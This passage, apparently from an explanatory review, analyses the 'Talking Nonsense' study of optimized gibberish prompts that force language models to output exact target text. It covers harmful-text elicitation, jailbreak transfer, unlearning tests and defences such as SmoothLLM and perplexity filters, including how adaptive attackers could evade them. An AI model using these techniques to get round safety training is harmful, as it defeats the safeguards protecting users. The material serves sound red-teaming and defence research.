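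The last token was by far the most important. The program could almost never delete it, and replacing it nearly always ruined the output. It often led naturally into the continuation. For example, one prompt contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ends in "they", and the model goes on to write that they attack the body's own tissues. In a chat model, the template puts a marker between the user's last token and the reply, so the last token of a Babel prompt can't lead into the target as directly.

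The importance of the last token may also partly explain a finding about punctuation. When Melamed and colleagues deleted one token at a time in their 2025 study, the most influential token was a punctuation mark more often than any other part of speech. This is better evidence of punctuation's importance than removing it all at once. But in all four optimized prompts that the paper prints with scores, the most influential token is also the last one. In one, deleting the final full stop had about six times as much effect as deleting the next most influential token. The natural prompts showed a similar pattern, so part of the effect may come from how models treat the end of any text.

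### Whether models understand such strings

A stricter test of understanding is whether a model can use the information in a garbled string for a task the search did not target. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. Shieh, whose claim that models can understand and learn from gibberish was mentioned earlier, co-wrote the paper.

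The team started with a readable passage, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. A search similar to GCG then changed the string token by token until two models could reconstruct the original passage from it. Finally, the researchers gave the string to other models along with a question in plain English. One set of questions was about invented people and things, so the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. These are the average accuracies of five models that took no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

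| Questions | Original passage | Shuffled words with added symbols | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The optimized strings did much better than the shuffled words, even though the shuffled version contained every word of the original. Recognizing keywords therefore can't explain the whole result. The models could recover some of the relations between the words. This matters most in arithmetic, where they have to match each number to the right object.

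However, the strings still contain many words from the original passages. When Duan and colleagues barred those words from the search, the results were much worse. Their evidence shows that models can read heavily garbled English, which is easier than reading a string with no familiar words. The English question also helped. As the model processed the question, its internal representation of the garbled passage moved closer to that of the original. A Babel prompt shares fewer words with its target and comes with no question, so these accuracies don't apply to it.

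Evil twins can also work on models other than the one used to find them. Melamed and colleagues (2023) tried 100 evil twins optimized for Vicuna on other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating for 75 of them, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Prompts that relied only on accidental features of Vicuna's weights would be unlikely to work so widely. But the search had started from readable prompts suggested by GPT-4, and many of the results kept key words from those prompts, including one that still contains "data model for a driver on a".

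Gibberish that nobody has optimized token by token appears to give much less control. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) mostly studied readable instructions unrelated to the task, but in one test they had a language model write gibberish instead. They left in a little English to set the answer format, placed the text before difficult multiple-choice science questions and kept the versions that worked best. Qwen3.5-27B answered 55% of the questions correctly with the gibberish, about the same as with the readable instructions, compared with 41% with the best standard prompt.

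The model can produce such a result without understanding the gibberish, since the question is readable and it can ignore the rest. To make the model always choose option A, however, the instruction itself had to convey something. Gibberish succeeded at this 57% of the time, compared with 99.7% for readable text that hinted at being first, and it also did worse than readable text on the other three models.

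## Harmful text, jailbreaks and how the paper was received

The abstract of *Talking Nonsense* ends with a claim about safety. Making the models write harmful text was no harder than making them write harmless text, "suggesting lack of alignment for out-of-distribution prompts". The argument runs as follows:

1. Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful text. If the training also worked on gibberish prompts, harmful targets should be harder to obtain than harmless ones.
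2. The harmful strings from AdvBench were the easiest targets for all four models.
3. Safety training therefore does not carry over to gibberish.

The measurements are clear enough, but whether they support the conclusion depends on how else AdvBench differs from the other texts and whether safety training would normally stop the models from repeating these sentences.

### Whether the comparison is fair

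AdvBench's average perplexity was low, so its harmful strings may have been easy to produce because their wording was predictable. Length could matter even more, since success fell steeply as targets grew longer. Suppose targets came in only two lengths, and LLaMA2-7B produced 71% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones, whatever their content. It would then produce about 41% of a group with equal numbers of each, and about 56% of a group with three short targets for every long one. Those are almost exactly its actual rates for Wikipedia and AdvBench, even though harmfulness has no effect in this example.

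A fair test would pair each harmful sentence with a harmless one of the same length and perplexity. It might show that safety training makes harmful sentences harder to obtain, an effect not visible in the raw figures.

Comparing the model families avoids part of the problem, because all four models were tested on the same targets. The success rate was higher for harmful strings than for Wikipedia sentences by 15 percentage points on Vicuna-7B, 6 on Vicuna-13B, 15 on LLaMA2-7B and 12 on LLaMA2-13B. If safety training made harmful strings in particular harder to obtain, this gap should be smaller on LLaMA-2, which had extensive safety training, but it was no smaller. LLaMA-2 was harder to control on every kind of text, including office emails, which looks more like a general resistance to strange input. This supports the paper's conclusion, although with 200 targets per group, chance could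 hide a difference of about 10 points.

Both LLaMA-2 models gave the harmful strings the lowest probability of the four kinds of text after the plain request "Repeat this sentence:", but the highest after gibberish Babel prompts. This is what one would expect if safety training made the models less likely to write harmful sentences but covered only readable requests.

Length also complicates this result. If LLaMA-2's high values come from its tendency to open with "Sure!", the penalty falls only on the first token, and log-perplexity averages that penalty over the whole sentence. A penalty of 25 adds 2.5 to the log-perplexity of a 10-token sentence but only 1 to that of a 25-token sentence. If the harmful strings were shorter than the others, they would look harder to elicit with a plain request, even from a model with no safety training.

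The argument is weak for Vicuna for a different reason. Safety training had done little to stop Vicuna from repeating harmful sentences when asked in ordinary English, so gibberish had hardly any protection to get past. After the plain request, emails were the least likely text, rather than harmful strings, and Vicuna-13B gave the tokens of harmful sentences an average probability of about 0.86.

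### Harmful text and harmful help

The search needs the whole target sentence before it can start, so someone who uses it to obtain a threatening message already has the message. Most people who attempt a jailbreak want something they don't have, such as working instructions, and a model that can be made to repeat a threat might still give no useful help with carrying it out. Forcing an exact text can still be useful in some cases, for example to embarrass the company behind a chatbot, or when other software acts automatically on the model's output.

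A later evaluation illustrates that a reply can contain harmful text without giving usable help. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models on several kinds of jailbreak, none of them optimized gibberish. For disguised harmful requests, another model acting as judge found at least some harmful content in 62% of the replies, but usable harmful content in only 7%. These figures are provisional because the researchers have not yet properly checked the judge against human ratings, and one person's preliminary check found much less harm.

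The exact match rate measures neither of these things, so the high rates for AdvBench can't be read as jailbreak rates.

The results therefore best support a fairly narrow version of the safety claim. On four small models from 2023, with no system message, a search with full access to the model could still produce many harmful sentences despite safety training. The comparison between model families also gives no sign that the training made those sentences much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. It is still unclear whether the training had any effect, and the results do not show how easily gibberish can extract new harmful information.

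### Text that a model was trained to forget

Cherepanova and Zou also tried their method on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular content. They used 60 sentences about Harry Potter as targets and ran the search on the original LLaMA2-7B and a version trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search succeeded for 66% of the sentences with the original model and 36% with the retrained version.

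Some of the targets are false, so these results don't show that the second model still remembered about a third of the material. One target gives the wrong names for Draco Malfoy's parents, which no model could have learned from the books. A prompt that produces a false sentence like this shows only that the prompt can control the model's output. The experiment with Jalen Brunson's sentence showed that the same applies to a true sentence, unless there is other evidence that the model knew it.

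Measuring what the model remembers would require a baseline of invented, false sentences with the same length and style. If the search also succeeded for 36% of those, the result for the real facts would be no evidence of memory. A higher rate for the true sentences would be much better evidence.

The drop from 66% to 36% is too large to be due to chance, so the extra training had an effect. The model may have lost its associations between the characters, in which case the prompt would have to supply information that the original model could fill in by itself. Or the training may have made the model harder to steer toward any text. Running the search on sentences unrelated to Harry Potter would help distinguish these explanations.

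Rakotonirina and colleagues tried to avoid this ambiguity in their own study of optimized prompts. Because such prompts sometimes make a model reproduce memorized text, they discarded passages that their model continued in much the same words as the original source. This filter and a minimum length for the continuation reduced 25,000 passages to about 5,000. They were studying how prompts produce text in general, whereas a study of unlearning would need to look closely at the memorized cases.

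For some purposes, it may not matter whether the model has retained a text. If a developer has promised that the model will never output it, any prompt that produces it breaks that promise. But the person searching for such a prompt must already know the text, so this kind of test cannot show that a stranger could recover forgotten material from the model.

### What a defender can do

Defenders can take advantage of the fact that Babel prompts look extremely improbable as text and that small changes usually stop them from working. Any change that alters the exact sequence of tokens but keeps the meaning of an ordinary request should therefore block most of them with little effect on other users.

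One defense against gibberish prompts is to have a model paraphrase each message before it reaches the chatbot. An ordinary question should keep its meaning, but a nonsense string is unlikely to keep its exact tokens. If the paraphrasing model can make out a garbled request in the string, it may turn it into plain English, the kind of input that safety training covers.

Retokenizing keeps the same characters but divides them into different tokens, for instance by splitting "Airport" into "Air" and "port". Models can usually still read text divided in unusual ways, but a Babel prompt depends on particular tokens. Stripping punctuation takes even less work, and it broke nearly all the prompts in the 2024 study. But it would ruin computer code and many mathematical questions, so it suits only some services.

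A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a majority vote on whether the replies amount to a jailbreak. If each change has probability α of disabling the attack, the chance that the defence works with N copies is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.7, roughly the figure for replacing one token of a Babel prompt, five copies give a success rate of 84%. If α is 0.9, roughly the figure for replacing two or more, the rate is 99%. The real figures would be somewhat different, because the formula treats all prompts as equally fragile when some are much tougher than others. According to Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published tests of SmoothLLM cut the success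 rate of GCG attacks to below 1% with changes to 10% of the characters. The price is several runs of the model for every message and somewhat worse answers to ordinary questions.

Not every defence against GCG suits Babel prompts. Erase-and-Check deletes words from the end of a message and passes each shortened version to a safety filter. It works well when someone has added gibberish to a readable harmful request, because one of the shortened versions is the request alone. A Babel prompt contains no readable request, so the filter would receive only shorter pieces of nonsense.

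A perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, should do better. Pratap and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Babel prompts on LLaMA2-7B had an average perplexity of about 124,000, compared with about 60 for natural prompts. Perplexity values vary between models, but this gap is wide enough to set a threshold within it. The main difficulty is that legitimate messages can also be improbable, especially if they are short or full of code. The earlier study therefore used a classifier that considered length as well as perplexity.

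Melamed and colleagues suggest detecting optimized prompts from the model's activations. A simple classifier could do this in their 2025 experiments, so a provider could run one at an intermediate layer and raise an alarm before the model finishes processing the prompt. They did not test the idea as a defence. A provider can also check the reply instead of the prompt. When a Babel prompt succeeds on a harmful target, the output is a readable harmful sentence, which should be easier to recognize than the nonsense that produced it.

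### Why these defences have limits

Cherepanova and Zou measured the fragility of prompts that had not been selected for robustness, since GCG does not favor prompts that still work after a paraphrase or look like normal text. An attacker who knows which defence is in place can search for prompts that survive it. That search would be harder, perhaps much harder, but the measured failure rates would not apply to the prompts it found.

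Attackers can also use readable prompts instead of gibberish. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 readable jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested six defences against them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials because their wording was not unusual. Erasing more words did not change the attacks' success rate, and random character changes increased it in one experiment. The prompts had not been adapted to the defences. The defences failed because they relied on features that readable prompts don't have.

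Paraphrasing produced mixed results in Niloy and Rahaman's small test. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. Each model was tested on only 20 prompts, so the increase amounts to two extra successes. The scoring was also unreliable because the program looked for standard refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, and so counted many refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks.

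The same test suggests that the empty system message in *Talking Nonsense* may matter. A system message telling the models to refuse harmful requests, however they were framed, cut the success rate by 40 percentage points on both models. The researchers did not check how many harmless requests it also made the models refuse. It is also unclear whether the instruction would help against a Babel prompt, because the search could fit the prompt to a known system message just as it does to an empty one.

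### How newer models fare

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG led to answers judged harmful in 63% of cases on a model with half a billion parameters, 40% on one with 1 billion and 4% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The study tested whether models would give harmful help, not whether they would produce exact sentences. Its search was also much smaller than Cherepanova and Zou's, with about 20,000 candidates per attempt instead of 256,000, so GCG might exceed 4% with a larger search.

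Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from different developers and were trained differently. Evidence on jailbreaks in general suggests that resistance does not simply rise with capability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that every leading model tested could still be jailbroken, although the time required had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credited the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

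Gibberish is one of several ways to attack a model, and one of the easier ones to detect when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. None of these evaluations repeated the exact-text test on a current leading model, so they provide no newer success rates to compare directly with those from 2024.

### Publication and later use

The April 2024 manuscript carries a note that it was under review for ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Cherepanova and Zou presented *Talking Nonsense* that year as a poster at an ICML workshop called Next Generation of AI Safety. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than main conference papers.

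The paper appears to have received no press coverage or substantial public discussion, apart from automatically generated summaries, and few later studies engage with its results. The clearest exception is the 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues, who cite it for the findings that changing a few tokens weakens optimized prompts and that short texts from familiar sources such as Wikipedia are easier to elicit. The first finding was also one of the reasons for their experiment on the models' activations.

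Other researchers studied similar questions without mentioning the paper. In December 2024, Rakotonirina and colleagues described their work as the first thorough analysis of gibberish prompts, and their review of earlier research omits *Talking Nonsense*. In a paper at the main ICML conference in 2025, Duan and colleagues asked whether unreadable strings are "truly devoid of meaning", which is close to Cherepanova and Zou's opening question. They wrote that systematic studies of these strings were lacking and did not cite the 2024 paper. As a result, nobody has directly compared the methods or tried to reconcile the findings, even where they address the same question.

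Both authors remained active in the area. Cherepanova and colleagues organized the *Red Teaming GenAI* workshop at NeurIPS, another major AI conference, where several talks and posters dealt with problems that also arise in *Talking Nonsense*. Jonas Geiping spoke about when adversarial attacks on language models matter, Schwarzschild and colleagues presented their work on memorization, and other researchers showed posters on realistic assumptions about jailbreakers and on whether unlearning holds up under attack.
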